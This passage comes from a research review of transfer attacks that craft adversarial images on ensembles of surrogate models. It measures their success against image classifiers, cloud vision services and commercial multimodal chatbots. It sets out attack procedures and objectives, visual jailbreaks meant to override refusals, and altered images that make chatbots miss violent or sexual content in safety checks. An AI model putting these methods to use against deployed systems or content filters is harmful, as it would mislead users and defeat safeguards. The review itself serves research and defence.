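|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normally trained | ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 80.3% | 47.8% | 32.5 |
| Transformer-like, normally trained | ViT-B | 42.6% | 35.2% | 7.4 |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 | 24.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |
| Transformer-like, adversarially trained | XCiT-S | 20.2% | 16.6% | 3.6 |

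The drops don't measure the importance of the four types equally well. Removing the normally trained convolutional networks takes away 80 of the 200 surrogates, while removing any other type takes away 40. ConvNeXt-T also partly makes up for removing ViT-B, because it is a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers. Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T could replace both normally trained types with about the same results.

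The small drops on the adversarially trained targets are best judged against DRAP's lead over the weakest attack in the study, which used no momentum. That attack recorded success rates of 14.6% on the convolutional group and 11.9% on the transformer-like group. Much of that is probably ordinary error, since robust classifiers often mislabel unaltered images. DRAP's rates were only about 10 and 8 points higher, respectively, so the 3.6-point drop on the transformer-like group removed nearly half of its lead there.

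Removing half the surrogates of one type, by contrast, made no significant difference to the attack's success against any of the four groups of targets. Twenty snapshots of a type thus worked about as well as 40. Even a quarter of the snapshots worked much better than none. Removing surrogates may also have shortened the attack, since the algorithm takes one step per surrogate, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern because DRAP already beat the other methods with 25 steps.

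### Normally and adversarially trained surrogates

Zheng and colleagues found that which targets a surrogate helped attack depended more on its training method than on its architecture. Removing convolutional surrogates usually lowered success on transformers with the same kind of training, and vice versa. But removing surrogates trained one way, normally or adversarially, had little effect on targets trained the other way. The researchers therefore advise an attacker who can use only a few types of surrogate to mix training methods before mixing architectures.

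Adversarial training makes a network rely less on the faint patterns that small perturbations can overwrite, which attacks on ordinary classifiers tend to exploit. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the directions in which pixel changes raise the loss of different networks. The larger the perturbations used in adversarial training, the less these directions matched those of normally trained networks. The researchers suggest that the altered training images lie outside the range of natural pictures, so the network effectively learns from different data. This mismatch in directions may be why Liu and colleagues at first found no gain from larger ensembles of ordinary classifiers against nine robust models.

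Including robust networks in the ensemble also does not guarantee that they influence the image. In Zheng and colleagues' targeted tests at 16/255, every method used the same five architectures, including the two adversarially trained ones. MI-FGSM with averaged logits succeeded on 0.0% of images against both groups of robust targets. AdaEA, which adjusts the weight of each surrogate, reached 13.3% and 11.4%, and CWA reached 6.4% and 7.5%.

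A likely reason is that robust networks tend to give less confident answers and respond less steeply to pixel changes, so three ordinary networks can dominate a plain average. CWA prevents this by normalising each surrogate's gradient separately. If adding one robust model to an average of logits brings no improvement, the result may therefore reflect the averaging rule more than the value of the model.

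### One better surrogate

An attacker can also improve a single surrogate instead of collecting more. Earlier work found, puzzlingly, that adversarial training with very small perturbations makes a network a better surrogate, while training with large ones makes it a worse one. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where attack success rose at first and then fell as the training perturbations grew.

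They explain the rise and fall with two quantities. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target:

S = (∇L_surrogate · ∇L_target) / (‖∇L_surrogate‖ ‖∇L_target‖)

Smoothness describes how slowly the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. It is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels, averaged over images, and a lower value means a smoother network. If the surrogate is smooth, a direction that raises its loss at the original image still raises it after several steps. If the target's gradients are similar to the surrogate's, that direction also raises the target's loss.

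Adversarial training with larger perturbations increases smoothness but reduces similarity. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity only when the perturbations are small. Zhang and colleagues looked for training methods that improve both. Their best surrogates came from combining a penalty on large pixel gradients with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low training loss.

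The data augmentations that gave the most accurate networks on new images gave the worst transfer, so high accuracy was a poor guide to a good surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking several networks with weights close to those of one of their improved surrogates could do worse than attacking the improved surrogate alone. The neighbouring networks may lack the properties that made the original a good surrogate.

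Later evidence supports this. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes DRA, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a single ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. At a budget of 16/255, DRA fooled ViT 75.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for MI-FGSM using four different convolutional networks as surrogates. Against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, the rates were 75.3% and 20.6%. The four-network ensemble did better than DRA on only one of the nine targets that were not among its surrogates, NRP, another defence that cleans images.

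This comparison is between one specially trained network and four ordinary ones, so the number of surrogates could still matter. An attacker could fine-tune all four networks in the same way, and that ensemble might beat DRA on ResNet-50 alone. But ranking these two attacks by number of surrogates alone would put the weaker one first.

### Many copies of one network

Several methods build an ensemble from a single downloaded network. They differ in how they produce the copies.

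- Ghost Networks randomly switches off parts of the network and perturbs its skip connections, the links that carry a block's input around the block. This requires no extra training, and the attacker can create new variants during the attack.
- Large geometric vicinity (LGV) continues training at a high learning rate, which keeps the weights moving around a region of low loss. The attacker saves copies along the way and attacks them one after another in random order.
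- More Bayesian Attack (MBA) uses one fine-tuning run to estimate a probability distribution over weights that fit the training data. The attacker samples networks from this distribution and raises their average loss.

Wang and colleagues tested all three. Their overall averages favour the ordinary ensemble because they include the four convolutional networks it uses as surrogates. The following averages cover only the other nine targets.

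| Attack | Starting networks | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 27.7% |
| Ghost Networks | ResNet-50 | 30.1% |
| LGV | ResNet-50 | 44.4% |
| MI-FGSM | Four convolutional networks | 52.2% |
| MBA | ResNet-50 | 63.0% |
| DRA (a single fine-tuned network) | ResNet-50 | 82.2% |

The benchmark lists all four convolutional networks as the source for every ensemble method, but the results suggest that some methods did not use all four. Ghost images fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time and Inception-v3 only 51.6%, which would be very strange if the attack had used both as surrogates. LGV's 80.6% on Inception-v3 also looks like transfer to a model that was not a surrogate. It is less clear whether MBA's 96.5% is transfer, so its place in the table is more tentative.

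Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of methods like Ghost to "limited diversity among ensemble members." That explanation fits Ghost, which gained little over plain MI-FGSM, better than it fits MBA. If MBA did start from ResNet-50 alone, its samples all derive from one network, yet they beat four networks with different architectures by almost 11 points.

Fine-tuning may have made each sample a better surrogate, so the number of samples may explain only part of the improvement. DRA shows how much fine-tuning can improve a single surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also note that earlier work treats SAM as an approximation to Bayesian sampling. Attacking with one MBA sample, then four, then 20, would separate the effect of the samples' quality from the effect of their number.

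Zheng and colleagues did vary the number of snapshots per network, from 0 to 40 in increments of five, with 0 meaning only the five pretrained networks. Average success was higher with snapshots than without and was highest at 40. More snapshots also meant more attack steps, but MI-FGSM and CWA gained nothing from additional steps on the five original networks.

CWA's success rate over the 31 targets averaged 34.5% with the five pretrained networks as surrogates, and a version adapted to all 200 snapshots averaged 44.9%. Going from 5 to 200 surrogates is 5.3 doublings, so the gain is about 2 percentage points per doubling. The gain varied widely across the four groups of targets.

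| Targets | CWA, five networks | CWA-style attack, 200 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normally trained | 59.6% | 80.2% |
| Transformer-like, normally trained | 25.3% | 39.0% |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| Transformer-like, adversarially trained | 19.2% | 19.8% |

Snapshots helped considerably against ordinary classifiers but hardly at all against robust ones, although 80 of the 200 snapshots came from robust networks. Some of the improvement may be due to the adapted attack, which also searches for flat regions slightly differently. Yang and colleagues gained about 9 points per doubling when they went from four to 20 separately trained networks. Their budget was four times as large, so comparing the two figures shows only roughly how much less a snapshot adds than a separately trained network.

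Random variants can still be a good use of computing time. In another test by Yang and colleagues, plain MI-FGSM averaged 40.6% success with three surrogates and 45.2% with four. Applying the Ghost method to the three surrogates gave 47.7% and took 4.8 minutes, compared with 5.4 for four plain surrogates. Applying Ghost to all four raised success to 53.3%, so the random variants and the additional real network each helped even when the other was already in use.

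### Searching over the weights

Choosing surrogates for a particular target would be easier if the attacker could learn something about it. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, use a few queries for this purpose. Their method, BASES, keeps a fixed set of surrogates, usually 20, and searches for the weights that each should have in the ensemble loss:

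w₁·L(f₁(x), y) + … + w_N·L(f_N(x), y), with w₁ + … + w_N = 1

The attack proceeds as follows.

1. Give every surrogate the weight 1/N, craft an image on the whole ensemble, and submit it to the target.
2. If the image fails, pick one surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with a higher weight for that surrogate and one with a lower weight. Rescale each set so that it adds up to 1.
3. Craft an image with each set and submit both images to the target.
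4. Keep the set that gives the lower loss on the target, move to another surrogate, and repeat until an image succeeds or the queries run out.

BASES searches over 20 weights, while an ordinary query attack may have to search over 150,000 pixel values. Against three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50), BASES succeeded in more than 90% of targeted attacks with about three queries per image on average. Cai and colleagues report that earlier methods needed at least 30 times as many. In untargeted attacks, BASES succeeded more than 99% of the time with one or two queries per image.

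Only the first query measures ordinary transfer, because the attacker crafts that image with equal weights and no feedback. Later points on the curve of success against queries count an image as a success if any version so far has worked. Suppose half the images succeed on the first query and the other half on the fifth. The average is three queries and the final success rate is 100%, but the transfer rate is 50%. Repeated attempts would raise the final rate even if the changes in weights were random.

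A curve of BASES results against the number of surrogates would have a similar problem. More surrogates may improve the first image, but they also give the search more weights to adjust. A rise in the final success rate would combine both effects, but an attacker who can't query the target benefits only from any improvement in the first image.

*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) used four surrogates to suggest directions for a query attack, which cut the number of queries by a factor of two to three. Query count is a different measure from transfer success. The paper also tested networks with random weights as surrogates, but these didn't produce the varied outputs on the target that the method needs, so extra networks were useful only if they had learned something relevant to the target.

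BASES shows that equal weights are often not the best choice for a given target. Cai and colleagues plot one example in which the target's loss falls as the weight shifts from an even split among three surrogates towards one of them. Changing the weights may therefore achieve some of the gain that seems to require more surrogates, but an attacker who cannot query the target has no direct way to find better weights.

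### When the new model is nearly a copy

Suppose an attacker has four equally weighted surrogates and downloads an exact duplicate of one of them under another name. The ensemble size goes from four to five, but the loss still depends on only four distinct networks. The duplicated network now has a weight of 2/5, and the others have 1/5 each. BASES tries out this kind of reweighting too, but here the attacker gets no feedback on whether it helps. If the attack instead draws surrogates at random from a pool, the duplicate makes it use that network more often.

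The differences between near copies of a network would by themselves add little to an attack. If the copies' gradients have a correlation of 0.9, the effective-number formula makes any number of them worth at most 1.1 independent networks. Retrained copies can do better than that, probably because averaging over nearby weights smooths the original network's loss. The attacker then has a better version of the same surrogate, which may still have little in common with a target of another type.

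One way to judge a new model is to attack it with the existing ensemble before adding it. If the ensemble already fools it almost every time, its gradient probably adds little. The three convolutional networks in Yang and colleagues' test fooled DPN-131 94.7% of the time but DeiT-B only 58.8%. Adding another convolutional network raised the rate on DeiT-B to at most 66.9%, while adding CaiT-S, a relative of DeiT-B, raised it to 93.8%.

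## Tests on commercial vision and multimodal systems

An outsider attacking a commercial system doesn't know its architecture or training data, and sometimes doesn't know which labels it can return. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, studied transfer under these conditions on four cloud image-recognition services, run by Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google. The tasks were naming objects and classifying people's gender. The researchers combined different surrogates, training sets and attack algorithms into 180 settings, started from 200 images per task, and tested 36,000 adversarial images.

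Attack success was difficult to define because the commercial services returned several labels from a much larger vocabulary than ImageNet's. Amazon's service labelled an unaltered picture of a baseball "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. A test that used only the top label would have recorded an error before any attack. Mao and colleagues therefore had to adapt the usual measures.

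Mao and colleagues used a single surrogate in each attack, trained or fine-tuned on a small dataset. The dataset for object classification had ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each, and the one for gender classification had 10,000 pictures of people. On average the attacks did poorly, though their success rates were significantly above zero. No architecture was consistently the best surrogate, and a network of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones. One-step algorithms transferred better than iterative ones, which is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that ten small steps without momentum did worse than one large step. None of the nine algorithms tested used momentum, so the results are a low baseline. They also don't measure the effect of adding a second surrogate, although the lack of a reliable best surrogate is a reason to combine several.

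Yang and colleagues later reported that their method, which draws surrogates from a pool, still outperformed existing attacks when tested on commercial image services and multimodal chatbots. Most of the recent work on commercial systems uses CLIP encoders as surrogates instead of ImageNet classifiers.

### Changing what a chatbot describes

A multimodal chatbot answers in free text, so the attacker has no fixed label to aim for. The usual solution is to choose a target image, such as a photograph of a cat, and alter the original until CLIP encoders give both images similar embeddings. With T encoders, f₁ to f_T, the problem is:

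maximise over x: (1/T) · [cos(f₁(x), f₁(x_target)) + … + cos(f_T(x), f_T(x_target))], subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If the chatbot's own vision encoder responds to the altered image in roughly the same way, its language model receives the features of a cat and describes a cat.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates, attacking six commercial models and three with public weights. Eleven of the encoders were vision transformers, and seven were trained on the same set of captioned images, so the 12 were probably equivalent to fewer than 12 independent surrogates. The averages below cover five target objects (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

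| Target model | Average, 8/255 | Average, 16/255 | "Cat", 16/255 | "Car", 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 99% | 52% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 99% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 91% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 92% | 50% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 98% | 54% |

The three open models averaged between 78% and 84% at the larger budget, so the commercial models as a group were no harder to fool.

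Doubling the budget raised the success rate for "cat" on GPT-4o from 58% to 99%, and the average over the five objects by 39 percentage points. For ImageNet classifiers, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds an estimated 5 points or so. At that rate, an attacker would need more than seven doublings to gain as much as the larger budget did. The comparison is rough because the surrogates and targets are different, but it shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

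A larger budget also makes the changes easier to see, though perhaps less than expected. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of a later attack, in which participants correctly identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. The participants were looking for alterations, which ordinary users wouldn't be.

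The target object mattered about as much as the perturbation budget. At 16/255, all six commercial models mentioned the target in at least 91% of cases when it was a cat, but in at most 55% when it was a car. Testing only cats would have made the attack seem to succeed almost every time.

### What the judge counts as success

The rates in the table use a lenient criterion: an attack succeeds if the description mentions the target object. Liu and colleagues used a stricter criterion on open models, under which the description also must not mention noise or editing. At 8/255, the lenient criterion gave success rates about 10 points higher than the strict one. The gap may be wider at 16/255, where the noise is stronger, but the 99% for "cat" was measured only with the lenient criterion.

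The commercial tests that varied the number of encoders used the strict question and the smaller perturbation budget. Success rose with the number of encoders, much as the logarithmic fit for classifiers would predict, and exceeded 30% for most objects. However, going from one encoder to twelve is only 3.6 doublings, so the tests cover a small range. The much higher rates at 16/255 were measured only with the full ensemble, so they don't show how much the last few encoders contributed, and three or four might already have been enough for "cat".

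Later studies usually ask a language model to score how similar the chatbot's description of the altered image is to its description of the target image. Zhao and colleagues count a score of 0.3 as a success, while *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 0.5. A description that gets the general scene right but the main object wrong could therefore count as a success under the lower threshold only.

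Zhao and colleagues also checked the descriptions for keywords that people had written for each target image. When they attacked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 69% of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 50% matched at least half, and 20% matched all of them. Their main success rate for the same attack was 60%, so how dangerous the attack appears depends heavily on which measure is reported.

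### Over 90% or over 80% on GPT-4o

An earlier abstract of the paper by Liu and colleagues gives a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o. A later version gives at least 80% and stresses the "exceptional resilience" of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The published rates for individual objects can account for both GPT-4o figures. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 99% of the time for "cat", 97% for "bird", 91% for "ship", 89% for "deer" and 52% for "car". Three of the five rates are above 90%, and the average is 94% without "car" and 86% with it. The lower headline figure summarizes this experiment better, and the change in the headline figure is no reason to think GPT-4o had become harder to fool.

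The same results only weakly support the claim that Claude is exceptionally resilient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average attack success rate at 16/255, but its 73% was only about 5 points below the rates for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model Pixtral Large. At 8/255, Claude was easier to fool than Gemini.

Zhao and colleagues attacked a later Claude model, Claude 3.7, with the same four encoders and a budget of 16/255. They succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 99% on GPT-4o and 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the order reversed in the next generations they tested. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, although it had succeeded every time on GPT-5. The judge changed from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol between the two sets of tests. A stricter or more lenient judge would have moved all the rates in the same direction, so the change of judge can't explain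 why Claude became easier to fool while OpenAI's models became harder. Resistance seems to depend more on the model version than on the company that made it.

### Two encoders or four

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2, an attack that uses four CLIP encoders. It builds on M-Attack, which at each step compares a random crop of the altered image with a random crop of the target image. They found that M-Attack's gradients at consecutive steps were almost at right angles to each other, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A vision transformer cuts an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch.

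M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops at each step. Averaging over correlated crops reduces noise in the same way as averaging over correlated surrogates, so extra crops can partly replace extra surrogates. Together with the method's other changes, this averaging raised the similarity between consecutive gradients from nearly zero to about 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues also compared combinations of encoders. They attacked three commercial models, first with pairs of encoders that shared a patch size, then with mixtures of four that each contained the pair with 32-pixel patches and two other encoders. DINOv2, in the first row, is a family of encoders trained on images without captions.

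| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Six different mixtures of four | 97–99% | 59–73% | 90–97% |

On Claude 3.7, the success rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the pair of surrogate encoders. Adding two more encoders to the best pair changed the rate by between −11 and +3 percentage points. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same additions raised the success rate by 31 to 38 points, because that pair was a poor choice for Gemini.

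A larger ensemble would have added almost nothing for an attacker who already knew the right pair for Claude. It would have helped other attackers a great deal, because all six mixtures worked fairly well on all three models. Much of the benefit of extra surrogates here comes from reducing the risk of a bad choice. The larger random draws from the 64 classifiers may have helped for the same reason.

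Zhao and colleagues chose their final four by submitting images to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and looking at the results, which is feedback that a pure transfer attacker lacks. The tests on newer models are therefore a fairer measure.

### Adding a different kind of surrogate

In those newer tests, Zhao and colleagues also tried adding two surrogates of other types to the four CLIP encoders: a DINOv2 encoder and a small multimodal model with public weights. They used a budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of original and target images.

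| Target model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2, four CLIP encoders | M-Attack-V2, six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Going from four surrogates to six, a little over half a doubling, raised attack success by 7 to 14 points on the three GPT-6 models. The other three models had hardly any room to improve. The gains on the GPT-6 models are much steeper than those from adding more ImageNet classifiers, probably because the two new surrogates differed from the first four. Adding a transformer to three convolutional networks had a similar effect in the experiments on classifiers.

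The optimisation method mattered even more. When Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on the same five surrogates used by the rival attack MPCAttack, it beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the GPT-6 models.

Differences of a few points in these tables may not be meaningful. The rate for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra is 60% in the main results, 68% in the experiment on budgets and 53% in a larger run with 1,000 image pairs. For GPT-6 Luna, the rates are 76%, 58% and 61%. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and a commercial model may answer the same question differently each time. Even allowing for this variation, the 18-point gap between the first two Luna rates is large. In the larger run, M-Attack-V2 also beats M-Attack, by 25 points on Astra and 29 on Luna.

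### O-Attack with one to four encoders

Nie and colleagues' O-Attack used only three CLIP encoders and averaged a success rate of 81.4% at a budget of 16/255 on six models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5). M-Attack averaged 39.7% with the same encoders.

Most earlier attacks compare the altered image with the target only at an encoder's final layer. O-Attack uses several late layers, after Nie and colleagues found that these also line up images with their captions, sometimes as well as the final layer does. It also switches off random parts of each encoder during the attack, which imitates having more encoders, as Ghost Networks do for classifiers. Finally, it rewards perturbations that work about equally well everywhere. For each encoder and each random view of the image, the attack calculates a similarity score r, and it then minimises

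−mean(r) + λ · variance(r)

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. One such term compares the altered image with the target image. Another compares it with captions of the target and of the original.

Nie and colleagues then changed only the number of encoders in the method. All the averages below cover the same six commercial models. FOA-Attack extends M-Attack by matching parts of the image as well as the whole.

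| Attack | CLIP encoders | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| O-Attack | 1 | 60.0% |
| O-Attack | 2 | 70.3% and 74.9% |
| O-Attack | 3 | 81.4% |
| O-Attack | 4 | 82.2% |
| M-Attack | 3 | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 3 | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 69.2% |

(Nie and colleagues describe the three reduced versions as having "two or one" surrogates and mention a single one-surrogate version, so the two middle results appear to come from different pairs.)

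The second encoder added 10 to 15 points, the third another 6 to 11, and the fourth less than 1. From one encoder to four, the average gain was about 11 points per doubling. The small gain from the fourth encoder is weak evidence of saturation after three, because the fourth had the same architecture as one of the first three and differed in its training data. The six rates that average 82.2% are all whole numbers, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used only 100 images for that row. With so few images, a true gain of several points could have gone unnoticed.

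O-Attack with one encoder beat FOA-Attack with three by almost 14 points, and O-Attack with three beat M-Attack-V2 with four by 12. An attacker using M-Attack would have gained more by switching methods than O-Attack gained from three extra encoders.

O-Attack also improved as encoders were added, which is consistent with the finding by Liu and colleagues that more encoders help. However, these results show that attacks can achieve high success rates on recent commercial models with fewer than a dozen surrogates. Nobody has yet run O-Attack or M-Attack-V2 on commercial targets with 12, 24 and 48 varied encoders, so it is unclear whether a large ensemble would improve these stronger methods much.

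Attacks succeed less often at smaller perturbation budgets. O-Attack's average success rate was 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255, and M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra was 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255. An experiment at 4/255 or 8/255 would therefore show more about the value of extra encoders than one at 16/255, where success rates against several models are already close to 100% and have little room to rise.

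### Which models the researchers attacked

The average of 81.4% depends on which models it includes. O-Attack averaged 77.1% over all ten models that Nie and colleagues class as frontier commercial systems, with a low of 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. It averaged 81.7% on 14 other widely used models, but only 49.2% on one of them, ByteDance's Seed 2.0. The commercial group includes Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6V, which the paper elsewhere describes as open-weight models.

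Some of the model names are imprecise. Nie and colleagues cite the documentation of Claude Sonnet 4.6 for "Claude 4.6" and the documentation of a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview for "Gemini 3.1". If they attacked those versions, neither was the largest model in its family. The xAI model is Grok 4.3 in the main results and Grok 4.1 in a test with questions about images.

Zhao and colleagues give more exact model versions, but they ran the GPT-6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low reasoning effort. More reasoning might help a model detect that something is wrong with an image. However, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning. Sometimes o3 detected suspicious patterns but still gave an answer that fitted the target image.

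When Nie and colleagues varied GPT-5.5's reasoning effort, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. They take this as a sign that reasoning can amplify the error, but a 6-point difference could easily be chance if the sample was small. A safer conclusion is that extra reasoning didn't protect the model, which makes sense if the language model is reasoning about features that are already wrong.

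The attacks also work when the prompt changes. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models specific questions about the original images, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered images to 16.1% under O-Attack. Any wrong answer lowers accuracy, and causing one is easier for the attacker than eliciting a particular description.

### Changing a description and overriding a refusal

The successful attacks above all made a model misinterpret an image. In a visual jailbreak, the attacker instead pairs a harmful request with an image meant to make the model comply when it would normally refuse.

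In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 multimodal models with public weights. They optimised images against one model or several at once. The images reliably jailbroke every model they were optimised against, including every member of an ensemble, but had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with a surrogate. Enlarging the ensemble therefore produced images that worked on more surrogates but did not make them transfer in general.

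The exception was transfer between almost identical models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run, which partly succeeded. Attacking a larger ensemble of models this similar to the target improved the results. Adding surrogates thus helped only when they came from nearly the same population as the target. This fits the bound by Zheng and colleagues, which suggests that more surrogates help little when the gap between populations is large.

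The two goals probably differ so much because they depend on different parts of the system. To change a description, the attacker only has to move the image to another place in the vision encoder's embedding space. Separately trained encoders organise images in broadly similar ways, since they all learn to put pictures of cats near each other. The attacker can use an ordinary photograph as the target, and the language model then processes the wrong input as usual.

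No ordinary photograph represents the instruction "ignore your safety training", so an attacker who wants to override a refusal has to find visual features that push the language model towards particular words. How the model responds to such unusual features depends on the component that connects it to the vision encoder, on the language model itself and on its safety training, all of which vary from product to product. Averaging over an ensemble of surrogates helps an attack transfer only if the models share a weakness beyond their individual quirks, and for refusals they may share few.

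This explanation fits the results but isn't proven, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for one image that would work with many harmful requests, whereas M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack make a new image for each pair of original and target. A universal image is harder to find even when there is no refusal to overcome. X-Transfer's universal perturbations did transfer to open multimodal models, but they only had to degrade captions and answers.

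A later paper, *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2026), tries to make visual jailbreaks transfer by correcting their over-reliance on particular features. Nie and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that attacks often lose much of their strength on unseen models. High success rates at changing a model's description of an image don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding, because those attacks don't test whether a model will comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

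Changing how a model describes an image can also defeat a safety check. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. After O-Attack altered the unsafe images, average detection fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, a model described a violent scene as people walking near a wall. Training the models to refuse more firmly would not have helped, because they did not recognize the violence.

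## Public model collections, risk estimates and defences

The attacks on commercial systems used at most a dozen public encoders, and the largest experiments on classifiers used 64 surrogates. An attacker can download more. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) gathered 190 image classifiers from only three sources. Far fewer of these would be independent surrogates for any one target. A defender can also prepare for attacks from public models by training on those attacks.

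### Entries, downloads and independent surrogates

The 190 classifiers include 81 ordinary ImageNet models from PyTorch, the project that includes Torchvision, and 92 defended models from RobustBench. The other 17 are ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes. Most of the RobustBench models are also for CIFAR-10, which leaves 102 candidates for an attacker with an ImageNet target. Timm and Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload models, offer more.

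For *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) chose models from Timm, Hugging Face, RobustBench and two smaller repositories, with 24 for each of three datasets. They wanted variety rather than a large number of models, so they tried to avoid choosing two with the same architecture or from the same paper.

A collection is less varied than its size suggests because many entries are versions of one another. People upload fine-tuned copies, later checkpoints and conversions to other file formats. Some of the encoders in X-Transfer's pools appear to be near copies of one another.

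Surrogates fine-tuned from the same model can be nearly interchangeable or quite different. FARE, TeCoA and Sim-CLIP are robust encoders that different teams made by adversarially fine-tuning CLIP. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks) put each encoder into the same multimodal model and attacked it at 4/255. Images made on FARE caused errors 11.6% of the time with Sim-CLIP, compared with 12.8% for images made on Sim-CLIP itself. With 500 test images, that difference is well within chance, so the two encoders are practically one surrogate for this purpose. TeCoA was only about half as effective as a surrogate for either. Images made on the original CLIP encoder almost never worked on any of the three.

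A family tree of models would help an attacker exclude near copies, but it wouldn't give the effective number of independent surrogates. Download counts are even less useful for estimating that number, since an encoder with a million downloads is still one surrogate. They are better evidence of which encoder a target is likely to contain.

### What the attacker needs

Sitawarin and colleagues define an attacker who has the weights of every public model for the task but can't train or fine-tune a network. The attacker may submit one or more altered images but can't run a query attack. The researchers have in mind systems such as authentication, where a failed attempt may get the attacker caught. Keeping the target's weights secret and limiting queries do little against such an attacker, who might need only one submission.

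Computing time is a modest obstacle. The plain momentum attack on Yang and colleagues' 20 surrogates should take under half an hour for 1,000 images. Attacking through a diffusion model that cleans images is slower, and took Wang and colleagues 2.3 minutes per image, or about 38 hours for 1,000.

Attacks work much better if the target reuses a public component. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built several versions of the multimodal model LLaVA with different vision encoders and the same language model. They scored captions with CIDEr, which compares a caption with human-written ones. Adversarial images made on the CLIP version at 4/255 cut that version's score from 126 to 3, but changed the scores of three versions with other encoders by less than one point.

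This contrast exaggerates the value of knowing the encoder, because the attacker had the whole CLIP version, including its language model, and the other three encoders were all adversarially trained. But it suggests that sharing a language model helps the attacker little if the encoders differ.

Reuse also affects how to interpret a curve of success rate against ensemble size. Suppose a target contains one of 20 popular encoders, each equally likely, and an attack works only if the ensemble includes that encoder. The success rate is then 20% with four surrogates, 40% with eight and 100% with 20, so it grows linearly with T rather than log T. If the target's encoder is private, the attacker cannot include it in the ensemble and has to rely on weaknesses that separately trained models share.

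### What a defender gives away by disclosing a defence

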